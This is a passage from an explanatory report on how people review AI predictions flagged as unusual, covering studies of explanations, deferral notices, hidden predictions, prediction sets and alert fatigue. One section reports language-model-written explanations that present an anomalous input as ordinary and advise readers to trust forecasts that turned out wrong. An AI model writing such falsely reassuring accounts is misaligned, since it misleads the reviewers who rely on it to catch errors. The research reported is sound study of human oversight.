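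The controls may also have drawn attention to the wrong features. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which are a better guide to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations could reinforce people's biases, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

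The interface didn't flag any cases, so these results aren't direct evidence of how people would handle a flag. Users could move the sliders to see how the prediction would change if a 22-year-old were 40, but the sliders didn't show that the training data contained nobody aged 22. Liu and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect OOD cases and show how similar each one is to the training data, but they didn't test this.

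The experiment also can't show what explanations add to the AI's answers alone, because every group that saw the answers also saw an explanation. Its models were simple linear ones that did little better than chance on young defendants, so people had few good answers to recognise.

### A fluent account of a false history

Language models can turn a list of feature contributions, such as SHAP values, into a few readable sentences. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such texts help a reader notice an unusual input. Their forecasting model predicts a French household's electricity use for one week from the household's use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned each forecast and its SHAP values into up to six bullet points for a lay reader.

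The same two language models then acted as the readers, and no people took part. The models judged whether each forecast was reliable, with or without the text. Their input always included the household's past consumption, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's average errors.

Lukassen and colleagues made an OOD version of each of the 60 test weeks by replacing the consumption values for the seven weeks before it. They set the most recent value to about 51 kWh for weeks in the cold season, a fifth below the lowest on record, and to about 328 kWh for weeks in the warm season, a fifth above the highest. An average week in the training data was about 178 kWh. Values further back were gradually smaller, down to 70 percent of the most recent one for the seventh week, with a little random noise. They then reran the forecasting model and generated new SHAP values and texts, so the explanations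 matched the altered numbers.

The table shows how often the judges were correct.

| | Normal weeks judged reliable | Altered weeks judged unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges, no text | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Both judges, with text | 98.3% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no text | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with text | 96.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o, no text | 100% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, with text | 100% | 0.8% |

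With the text, the judges recognised half as many altered weeks. Nearly all of this drop comes from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o recognised only 3 of the 60 altered weeks without the text, so it had little room to get worse. Both models are old by late 2026, and a newer one might recognise that 51 kWh is odd for a week in January regardless of the text.

"Correct" also has a narrow meaning here, because the judges were told to call a forecast unreliable if its inputs looked unusual, and the size of the forecast's error didn't affect their scores. For the normal weeks, "reliable" counted as the correct answer even for forecasts that were wrong by as much as 80 percent. The experiment therefore measures whether readers notice an unusual input when there is no flag, not whether readers who have seen a flag can tell that the model is wrong.

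### How the text reassures

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the text makes the abnormal input seem reasonable. In an invented example, the text for an altered January week reads "Low consumption in recent weeks lowered the forecast". This accurately describes what the forecasting model did, but it presents the strangest thing about the input as an ordinary reason and omits that no week in the training data was ever that low. The group had thought a language model might mention the anomaly unprompted, since its general knowledge includes the fact that people heat their homes in winter, but the texts presented the misleading contributions as if they made sense.

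The texts also advised readers on how far to trust the forecast. The prompt asked the language models to explain how much confidence the forecast deserved, and they could use the forecasting model's average errors to judge this. In an example for a normal week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader could "reasonably trust the prediction" and should allow a margin of 25 kWh, but the household used 33 kWh more than predicted. For an altered week, the average error on normal weeks is an even worse guide to how far off the forecast might be.

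DeepSeek-R1's answers are also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that any fluent text makes a reader less suspicious. With the text, it called fewer altered weeks unreliable, but also fewer normal ones (3.3 percent instead of 10 percent). We can compare the two changes by dividing the odds of the answer "unreliable" without the text by the odds with it:

altered weeks: (0.55 / 0.45) / (0.292 / 0.708) ≈ 3.0

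normal weeks: (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.033 / 0.967) ≈ 3.3

The odds fell about threefold in both cases, so the text may have made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to call weeks unreliable in general, rather than hiding what was strange about the altered weeks. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-R1 called normal weeks unreliable only ten times in total.

Another of the group's experiments had a similar result. As with the fraud analysts, accuracy hardly depended on whether the explanation was real. The judges estimated how large each forecast's error was, and some of them saw a sham text that described a different week. They were right 45.0 percent of the time without a text, 47.9 percent with the real text and 45.8 percent with the sham one, and these differences were not significant. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the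 sham one. The increase in confidence was significant for the real text and nearly significant for the sham one.

Lukassen and colleagues didn't try sham texts on the altered weeks, which would have helped distinguish the two mechanisms. A better text could fix the problem if the cause is that the current text leaves out the anomaly, but it would help less if any fluent text makes readers less careful. The group suggests showing a separate warning about the unusual input before the text. This might help in either case, but they haven't tested it.

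### Would a text about the flag do the same?

A text explaining the flag would include what the forecast texts left out, for example "Consumption in the last seven weeks was below anything in the training data". That sentence seems unlikely to make the input sound normal.

The sentence about the flag could cause the opposite mistake, though. If the family has been away since November and won't be back until February, the forecast of low consumption is right and the flag is a false alarm, but the sentence is still true and sounds like a good reason to reject the forecast. Explaining the flag encourages people to trust the detector and accept the flag, just as explaining the prediction encourages them to trust the model and override the flag.

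An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers accept 80 percent of correct flags and 30 percent of false alarms, and a written explanation triples their odds of accepting any flag, the opposite of what happened with DeepSeek-R1. They would then accept about 92 percent of correct flags and 56 percent of false alarms. Out of 100 flags, the number they judge correctly would fall from 72 to about 53 if 20 of the flags are correct, but rise from 78 to about 83 if 80 are.

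No experiment seems to have measured how well written or interactive explanations work when the data have shifted. In the apartment-price study, a written warning that named the unusual combination of rooms helped people correct the model, but it never appeared on an apartment that the model had priced well. Other studies of written explanations concern predictions rather than out-of-distribution flags, and they give reasons for caution. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps in a large study of clinicians making simulated clinical decisions. The written explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with heatmaps.

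In the same study, an explanation's usefulness depended strongly on whether the explanation and the advice were both correct or both incorrect. This makes sense because a poor explanation can alert people to the bad advice it accompanies. People lose that signal when a language model writes equally smooth explanations for good and bad answers.

The effort needed to check an explanation may also matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found more over-reliance with written explanations than with highlights, on tasks of both medium and high difficulty. They had predicted this because the highlights were easier to take in. By the same reasoning, a short message about a flag, such as "51 kWh last week; lowest in the training data: 64 kWh", should lead to less over-reliance than a paragraph, because the reader can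 quickly check it against the record. But that check only confirms that the input is unusual. To decide whether the forecast is wrong, the reader still has to find out why consumption is so low.

### Feeling informed and deciding well

Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and people like the explanations they write. Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people in August 2026 and showed them seven explanation displays, each once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that they understood how the model being explained worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

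One of the seven displays, a heatmap of a suspected defect on a circuit board, did explain a flag. It came from the factory experiment in which heatmaps helped workers. The text explained the colours, pointed to a connector on the left of the board and advised the reader to check for a missing or misaligned component. It also said that the heatmap showed where the anomaly was but not what had caused it. Felt understanding rose by 0.53 points for this display, more than for any other.

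This result is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to be able to read a heatmap, but it isn't evidence that they would judge flags better. The participants didn't decide whether the board was defective, so there were no judgments to score as right or wrong. The understanding score would have risen whether a text helped people see why a false alarm was false or persuaded them to accept the false alarm.

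The text also came close to advertising heatmaps. The prompt included an instruction to report any accuracy improvements in the source study, so the text included how much heatmaps had improved the factory workers' accuracy. That is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it isn't evidence about whether this particular flag is right. Lukassen and colleagues' texts had a similar flaw, since they presented the model's average error as a reason to trust a single forecast.

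Participants whose sense of understanding rose the most also tended to gain the most trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect real understanding or an illusion of it. The gains were largest among people who rarely used such displays, who are probably the least able to notice a mistake in the text. Participants didn't spend significantly longer on the pages with text, although there was much more to read, so they may have skimmed the text or looked less closely at the picture.

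An earlier test with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o found similar increases, of 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust. The newer model's texts may well be more accurate, but we couldn't tell from these ratings. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study likewise found interactive explanations more useful but didn't make better decisions with them.

### Practising on the system's mistakes

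Showing people beforehand that both the AI and its explanations can be wrong might keep explanations from reassuring them too much. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this with 234 people at Delft University of Technology in *To Err Is AI!*. Participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer.

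Everyone judged ten reviews before a training phase and ten after it, and the AI was right about eight in each set. In the training phase, three of the four groups examined the AI's work on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlights where they thought necessary, said whether the AI's answer was right, and then saw what they had missed. The AI was wrong about four of the eight, and its highlights were uninformative in four. The control group judged the eight reviews without feedback.

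The results for the three groups that examined errors were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The training made people rely on the AI less, but not more selectively. They didn't keep their own answer more often when the AI was wrong, as they would have if they had learned to recognise its errors. The drop in accuracy was significant, but part of it could be due to tiredness, because the study compared accuracy before and after the training and sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

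People also didn't get better at estimating how often the AI was right. Across all groups, they thought it had been right about 5.8 times out of ten, both before and after the training phase, when the true figure was eight. Seeing it fail on half of the practice reviews probably didn't help. He and colleagues chose that rate to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the AI's true accuracy. The decline seemed clearest in the group that saw the AI's mistakes first, which they attributed to a bad first impression, but the order of the practice reviews made no significant difference.

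A general loss of trust does less harm when the AI is wrong more often, as we would expect it to be on flagged inputs. But a reviewer who has only learned to distrust the model will accept false alarms along with correct flags. Reviewers might do better if they practised on the kinds of input that cause flags, such as X-rays of children, and were told which of the model's diagnoses were right. The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't test this, because all the reviews it used came from the same collection as the AI's training data and none was flagged.

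## What happens when the system withholds its prediction

Practice on a model's mistakes didn't teach people in the hotel-review experiment to recognise its errors. Another approach is to withhold the model's prediction when a detector flags an input. A person then makes the decision without seeing an answer that may be wrong, so they can't copy it.

Abstention also takes a decision away from the reviewer. If the system hides the model's answer, it has in effect already accepted the flag, and the reviewer can override it only by trusting an answer they haven't seen. Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, distinguish letting an AI act without knowing its output from judging an output one has seen. Hiding the answer keeps it from misleading people, but they also can't recognise when it is right.

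### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, all based on real records. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. For each cause, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the standard treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

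The first three patients came without any AI. For the other six, an AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, and three of these patients had at least one cause for which the score was probably wrong. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful scores, next to the remaining ones. The results for the causes with doubtful scores were:

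| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the scores removed the overtreatment they had caused, but not the undertreatment. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI, a significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

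Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. This mistake was probably less likely here than in most real systems, because the clinicians had to confirm before starting the cases that a deferral wasn't evidence for or against the condition. Or the visible scores may have drawn their attention to the other causes. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may treat the heart failure and forget to give antibiotics.

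The study doesn't firmly establish that the message caused the increase in missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome, and withholding the scores brought it back almost to the level without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Clinicians also always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with those patients. The study randomized clinicians only between the two AI groups, and both groups missed nearly the same share of needed treatments, so withholding the scores didn't prevent the undertreatment.

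The 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice accounted for most of the increase. They missed 30 percent of needed treatments without AI and 43 percent when the system deferred. The 78 who had used one missed 35 percent without AI and 37 percent when it deferred. This analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

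The experiment also made abstention unusually likely to help, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Only about one in ten of the withheld scores was right. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong without access to the true answers. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, used language models to predict another model's errors in reading contracts, and the best of them caught only 30 percent of the errors. Those language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

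No clinician saw an OOD flag or a reason for the deferral. An OOD flag would normally apply to the whole X-ray. A system that abstained because of it would therefore hide all three scores, leaving no visible score to compete with the missing ones. But a hospital might prefer to hide only some answers about an unusual patient. In children, it could hide reports of enlarged hearts, which are usually wrong, and show reports of pneumothorax, which are usually right. Reviewers would then see the same mixture of visible and missing answers as these clinicians did.

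### A notice, an answer or both

When a system defers to a reviewer, it can show that it has deferred, what it would have predicted, both, or neither. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested all four options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their model sorts photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contain an animal. It scores each photograph from 0 to 1 and defers when the score falls between two limits, which happens for about 1 percent of photographs. These deferrals flag uncertainty rather than unusual inputs, but the reviewer's job is similar.

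The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, 20 with each combination. The model was right on half of them, so copying it would have given 50 percent accuracy.

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what its answer was. Bondi and colleagues suspect that being told of the deferral made people concentrate harder, because it implied that the photograph was difficult, but they didn't record how long people looked at the photographs.

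For the photographs that the model had got wrong, people shown only its prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With each of the other three displays, people were right about half the time. So a wrong prediction misled people when it appeared alone, but did little damage with a deferral notice beside it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to show the model's prediction next to a flag.

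It also means the notice didn't help people correct the model's errors, since they were still only guessing on those photographs. Its benefit must have come mainly from photographs the model had classified correctly. Concentrating harder may help people spot an animal that is small but visible, but not one that is too well hidden for either them or the model.

People and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong, which helps explain why showing predictions did more harm than good. People had often reached the same answer without the prediction when the model was right, but were often unsure, and so easier to influence, when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when people had little confidence in their own judgement, and by 4.5 points when they had more.

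Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same display would be best for other tasks or for experts. They gave the survey to two people who work with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the two responded somewhat differently to the other messages.

### Hiding answers about unusual photographs

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 599 people label photographs by choosing from 1,000 categories. Each person saw 16 photographs, of which 12 were out-of-distribution, with heavy artificial blur, snow or frost that made them unlike the model's training data.

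One group saw no predictions, another saw the model's top answer with its confidence, and a third saw its top ten answers. A fourth saw a prediction set, a list of categories just long enough to include the true one about 95 percent of the time on ordinary photographs. The list gets longer when the model is less certain. No group saw a flag or a deferral notice.

Zhang and colleagues divided the photographs by how well the model handled them. The model's top answer was right for all 20 "easy" distorted photographs but only 1 of the 20 "hard" ones. These groups therefore show what happens when a system withholds right answers and when it withholds wrong ones.

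| Distorted photographs | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 71% at most | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, shorter sets | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, longer sets | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The 71 percent is an upper limit. People who saw no predictions labelled 41 percent of all 16 photographs correctly, or about 6.6. About 2.3 of these were for the six hard distorted photographs, which leaves at most 4.3 correct answers for the six easy distorted ones. The true figure is probably much lower, because some of those 4.3 must have been for the ordinary photographs.

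People were 7 to 11 points more accurate on hard photographs when they didn't see the model's top answer, but at least 18 points less accurate on easy ones. If a detector had flagged all the distorted photographs and the system had hidden every answer, accuracy on them would have been at most about 55 percent, compared with 59 percent when people saw the top answer. Whether to hide the model's answer on unusual inputs should therefore depend on how often the model is wrong about them, not just on the fact that they are unusual.

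A prediction set is a compromise between showing one answer and showing none. On hard photographs with shorter sets, which still had 30 categories on average, showing the set nearly doubled accuracy compared with showing no prediction. The longer sets, which had about 91 categories, didn't improve accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be best for those photographs. A set is useful when there are many possible answers and a person might not think of the right one. It would do little for a question such as whether a heart is enlarged, because the only set that could express uncertainty is "yes or no".

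### How often must the model be wrong?

All three experiments allow a rough estimate of when hiding an answer is worthwhile. Let q again be the share of wrong answers, this time among those the system could hide. If hiding a wrong answer raises people's accuracy by g points and hiding a right one lowers it by l points, hiding is better when

g × q > l × (1 − q), or q > l / (g + l)

| Task | Gain from hiding wrong answers (g) | Loss from hiding right answers (l) | Hiding is better if q is above |
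|---|---|---|---|
| Treating respiratory failure | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Diagnosing its cause | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Finding animals | 8.7 | 5.1 | 37% |
| Labelling distorted photographs | 9 | at least 18 | at least 67% |

The losses in the two medical rows come from comparing clinicians who saw accurate scores with clinicians who had no AI. They would be larger if a deferral message made people do worse than they do without AI. The animal figures compare showing only the prediction with showing no message. A wrong prediction did less harm when a deferral notice appeared with it, so hiding the prediction would help less in that case. All the rows weight every mistake equally, which is clearly wrong for a missed antibiotic.

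Even so, the estimates agree on the clearest cases from the study of children's X-rays. The system should hide its reports of enlarged hearts, because their error rate (88 percent) is above every threshold in the table, and show its reports of pneumothorax, because their error rate (11 percent) is below every threshold. The decision is much closer for the Serengeti model, which was wrong on 42 percent of the photographs it deferred on in normal use.

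The thresholds differ mainly because people differ in how well they can do without the model. Someone choosing among 1,000 categories for a blurred photograph loses a lot when the system withholds a correct answer, while someone looking for an animal loses less. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) gives the example of a model that is uncertain about a type of melanoma that the doctor is even less accurate at detecting. It may then be better for the model to predict anyway. This matters for OOD flags because an input that is unusual for the model can also be unusual for the reviewer. An image of an infant's chest may be nearly as unusual for a radiologist who works only with adults as it is for the model.

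Economists have reached different conclusions about showing AI predictions in general. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The study concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to leave cases either to the AI or to a person working alone, and only rarely to a person with AI help. The Serengeti results show why assuming independence is a problem. If people and models fail on the same images, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

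In a later fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. But almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. Neither study concerns inputs that a detector had flagged as unusual, but they suggest that whether people see the prediction may matter less than whether the right cases are sent to them.

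### Advice after an abstention

Reviewers see many cases, so an abstention on one could affect how they treat the model's answer on the next. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating retirement savings. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned whether their answers were right.

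The analysis included 455 people. For 242 of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions in the middle of the session, and the screen read "No advice available". The researchers chose these two decisions at random, so the abstentions were unrelated to the quality of the advice. The other 213 people received advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

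| Accepted the later advice | Advice every time | After abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

"Felt expert" refers to the 30 percent of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. With abstentions, this group increased by 15 points and the others decreased by 5. The difference between the groups was significant, but the decrease was not significant on its own. Participants' accuracy at the start didn't predict how they would respond, so the difference seems to depend on how competent people feel.

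Abstention mainly kept people from becoming less willing to accept the system's advice. When people who felt expert had started with a wrong answer, the two groups accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention (61 and 57 percent). Afterwards, acceptance was 67 percent in the group with abstentions and 41 percent in the group that always received advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. People who felt expert did report less of this burden after abstentions, averaging 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the lower burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

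The group that always received advice also had a less pleasant experience because the AI disagreed with them about three times before the final decisions, compared with once in the other group. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended an alternative that was just as good as the best answer, even to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that participants who saw more disagreement became less willing to accept advice, but the study compared abstention with somewhat unnecessary advice.

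Greater acceptance is useful only if the advice is good. In this experiment it always was, so the results can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice, which is the more important skill for reviewers of flags. The abstentions also immediately reduced the share of decisions that ended with a good answer. During the four middle decisions, that share was 83 percent in the abstention group and 91 percent in the other group. A detector with many false alarms would cause similar losses, because each false alarm would hide an answer that could have helped.

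In the last two decisions, people who felt they were experts reached a good answer 87 percent of the time after abstentions and 78 percent without them. Everyone else did so 85 percent of the time after abstentions and 90 percent without them. A specialist who reviews flags all day may benefit from a system that sometimes gives no answer, while a less confident colleague may not. But nobody in the experiment was chosen for professional expertise, and a session of about 15 minutes can't show what happens over months.

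### Adding a reason to the notice

None of these experiments compared deferral notices with and without a reason. The clinicians and the people looking for animals saw only that the model had deferred. Participants in the finance experiment read in advance that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be valuable. This explanation was the same for every case, and it was false because the AI abstained at random. Wolczynski and colleagues didn't test other reasons, such as uncertainty.

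The closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in which 43 people checked whether statements were consistent with a confidentiality agreement. They reviewed only cases that the model had got wrong, and were told that it had probably made a mistake. Some saw the words that had most influenced the model, and others saw the most influential training examples. On average, participants rated the effect of these explanations on their decisions between slight and moderate.

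The highlighted words often helped people find the relevant passage, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This suggests that a system could hide a doubtful answer and still show the evidence behind it. However, we can't tell from this experiment whether explanations improved decisions, because everyone had one. It also provides no evidence about false alarms, because all the warnings were correct. The explanations were of the model's prediction, not of a flag.

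The reference answers were also a problem. One of the researchers checked 29 of the cases and changed the reference answer in 11, which raised the participants' score on those 29 from 35 to 79, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Cases that are hard for a model can also have wrong reference answers, so a test of flags that doesn't check for this could give good reviewers low scores.

A reason might still correct the misunderstanding Jabbour and colleagues suspect. A clinician who sees only "The model defers to you" has to guess why the score is missing. A message such as "No pneumonia score: the model was not trained on children" makes it clear that the reason is unrelated to the patient's health. The clinicians had already confirmed in general terms that a deferral was not evidence against a condition, and they still missed more treatments, so a reason would probably have to appear with each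 case.

Hiding the answer would also change how the reviewer can use the reason. If the answer is visible, the reviewer can use the reason to check it, for example by asking whether a child's anatomy could explain a report of an enlarged heart. If the answer is hidden, the reviewer can only use the reason to decide what to watch out for when reading the X-ray unaided. Doctors' preferences are unlikely to settle whether to show the answer, since doctors in the pneumonia study disagreed about whether they wanted warnings about unreliable advice at all. A test would need to compare four displays, with the answer shown or hidden and the reason present or absent, and include flags on inputs that the model had handled correctly.

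## How to design the review of flags

A designer has to make several choices, including whether to show the model's answer. The right choices depend on how many flags reviewers receive and how many are correct.

### Fifty-nine flags for 13 failures

A model at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston outlines the liver on CT scans to help doctors measure it and plan surgery. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on this model with scans of 400 of the centre's patients. Three medical readers rated the outlines and judged, by majority vote, that 13 needed major corrections.

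The best detector uses the fact that the model combines five networks, each trained on a slightly different selection of scans. Each network draws its own outline, and the detector raises a flag if too little of their surfaces lies within 2 millimetres of one another. It caught all 13 failures. Its specificity, the share of good outlines that it let through, was 0.88, so it flagged the other 12 percent by mistake:

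false alarms: 387 × 0.12 ≈ 46

share of flags that are correct: 13 / (13 + 46) ≈ 22 percent

On scans of 100 patients from nearly 70 other sites, the model failed five times. The detector again caught all five, but its specificity fell to 0.77. That implies 95 × 0.23 ≈ 22 false alarms, so 5 of the 27 flags, or about 19 percent, were correct.

These are good results for a detector. A reviewer can find the same 13 failures by checking 59 scans instead of 400. A common detector based on the model's confidence caught only seven of the 13 and raised about 77 false alarms. But even with the best detector, roughly four in five flags are false alarms, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer.

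Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer overrides 80 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the correct flags.

| | MD Anderson (400 scans) | Other sites (100 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 13 | 5 |
| False alarms | 46 | 22 |
| False alarms the reviewer accepts | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Correct flags the reviewer overrides | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Share of accepted flags that are correct | 57% | 52% |

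In 10,000 scans like those at MD Anderson, this reviewer would send about 230 good outlines for correction and let about 16 failures through.

The detector may also do worse in future. It caught all 13 failures in the test, but a detector with a true catch rate of about 80 percent could have done the same. Sensitivity (the share of failures caught) and specificity (the share of good outlines left unflagged) added up to 1.88 in the test, but only 1.64 on the separate 400 scans that Bennett and colleagues used to set the threshold. On those scans, the detector must have missed some failures or flagged over a third of the good outlines.

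The readers also did not fully agree on what counts as a failure. The most experienced radiologist rated about 10 percent of the 400 outlines as failures, compared with 3 percent by majority vote. Some of the 46 false alarms were probably correct flags by that radiologist's standard.

### When correct flags are rare

Experiments in which a third or half of the cases are errors can make reviewers look better than they would be at work, partly because of arithmetic. If half of the flags were correct, 83 percent of those our invented reviewer accepted would be correct, instead of 57 percent.

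People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so only about 1 percent of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

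The clinic and the test session differed in more than the share of cancers, but laboratory work also suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16 percent when they appeared in one in ten, and 30 percent when they appeared in one in a hundred.

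*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. Larger studies found smaller shifts, so the average may exaggerate the effect.

A shift of this kind can raise overall accuracy while letting more failures through. Suppose that our reviewer's figures come from an experiment in which half of the flags were correct, and that at work the reviewer demands half a standard deviation more evidence before accepting a flag. In the usual model of such decisions, the reviewer would then override 91 percent of the false alarms instead of 80, and 13 percent of the correct flags instead of 5. On the 59 flags from MD Anderson, overall accuracy would rise from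 83 to 90 percent, but the number of failures let through would more than double.

The detector itself reduces this problem, because 22 percent of the liver scans it flagged had failed outlines, compared with 3 percent of all the scans. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift is larger when targets become rarer by a larger amount, so reviewers of these flags would be in a much better position than radiologists who screen mammograms. They would be closer to the radiologists' position if the detector raised 20 false alarms for every correct flag.

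### Too many alerts

Hospitals have long experience with warnings that are mostly unnecessary. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than a million reminders, such as a reminder to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and less than 1 percent of the drug warnings.

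Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline as clinicians got used to them. Ancker and colleagues' study was observational, so the number of reminders may partly reflect how complicated the patients were. Still, the results suggest that removing uninformative flags would help more than redesigning the warning every few months.

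Repeat flags for the same patient could be common in the review of scans. Bennett and colleagues found 1,890 suitable scans from 892 patients, about two each, in the centre's records for the second half of 2024, although they used only one scan per patient. A liver with large cysts could be flagged for the same reason every time. The system could show the previous decision ("January: left lobe missing, outline corrected") as a starting point, but this also makes it easy for the reviewer to repeat an earlier mistake.

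A flag should appear when the reviewer is about to use the model's answer. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose.

The override rate is a poor measure of how well the review works, because even a reviewer who never made a mistake would override 78 percent of the liver flags. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that people override alerts for good reasons as well as from fatigue, and recommends also tracking response times and the reasons for overrides. Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason when they override a serious alert, but according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing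 patterns*, studies have shown this to be feasible only at single sites.

### What to ask, and when

The simplest review screen has two buttons, "accept" and "override". It leaves unclear what a reviewer means by "override", which could be that the input is ordinary or that it is unusual but the model is right anyway. Two separate questions would remove the ambiguity:

- Is this input unlike the training data?
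- Is the model's answer wrong?

Only the answer to the second question, whether the model handled the input correctly, should decide what happens to the patient. Engineers can use both answers to decide what to fix. Many unusual inputs that the model handled correctly suggest that the detector is too strict about a certain group. If the model got an ordinary input wrong, a better detector of unusual inputs won't help.

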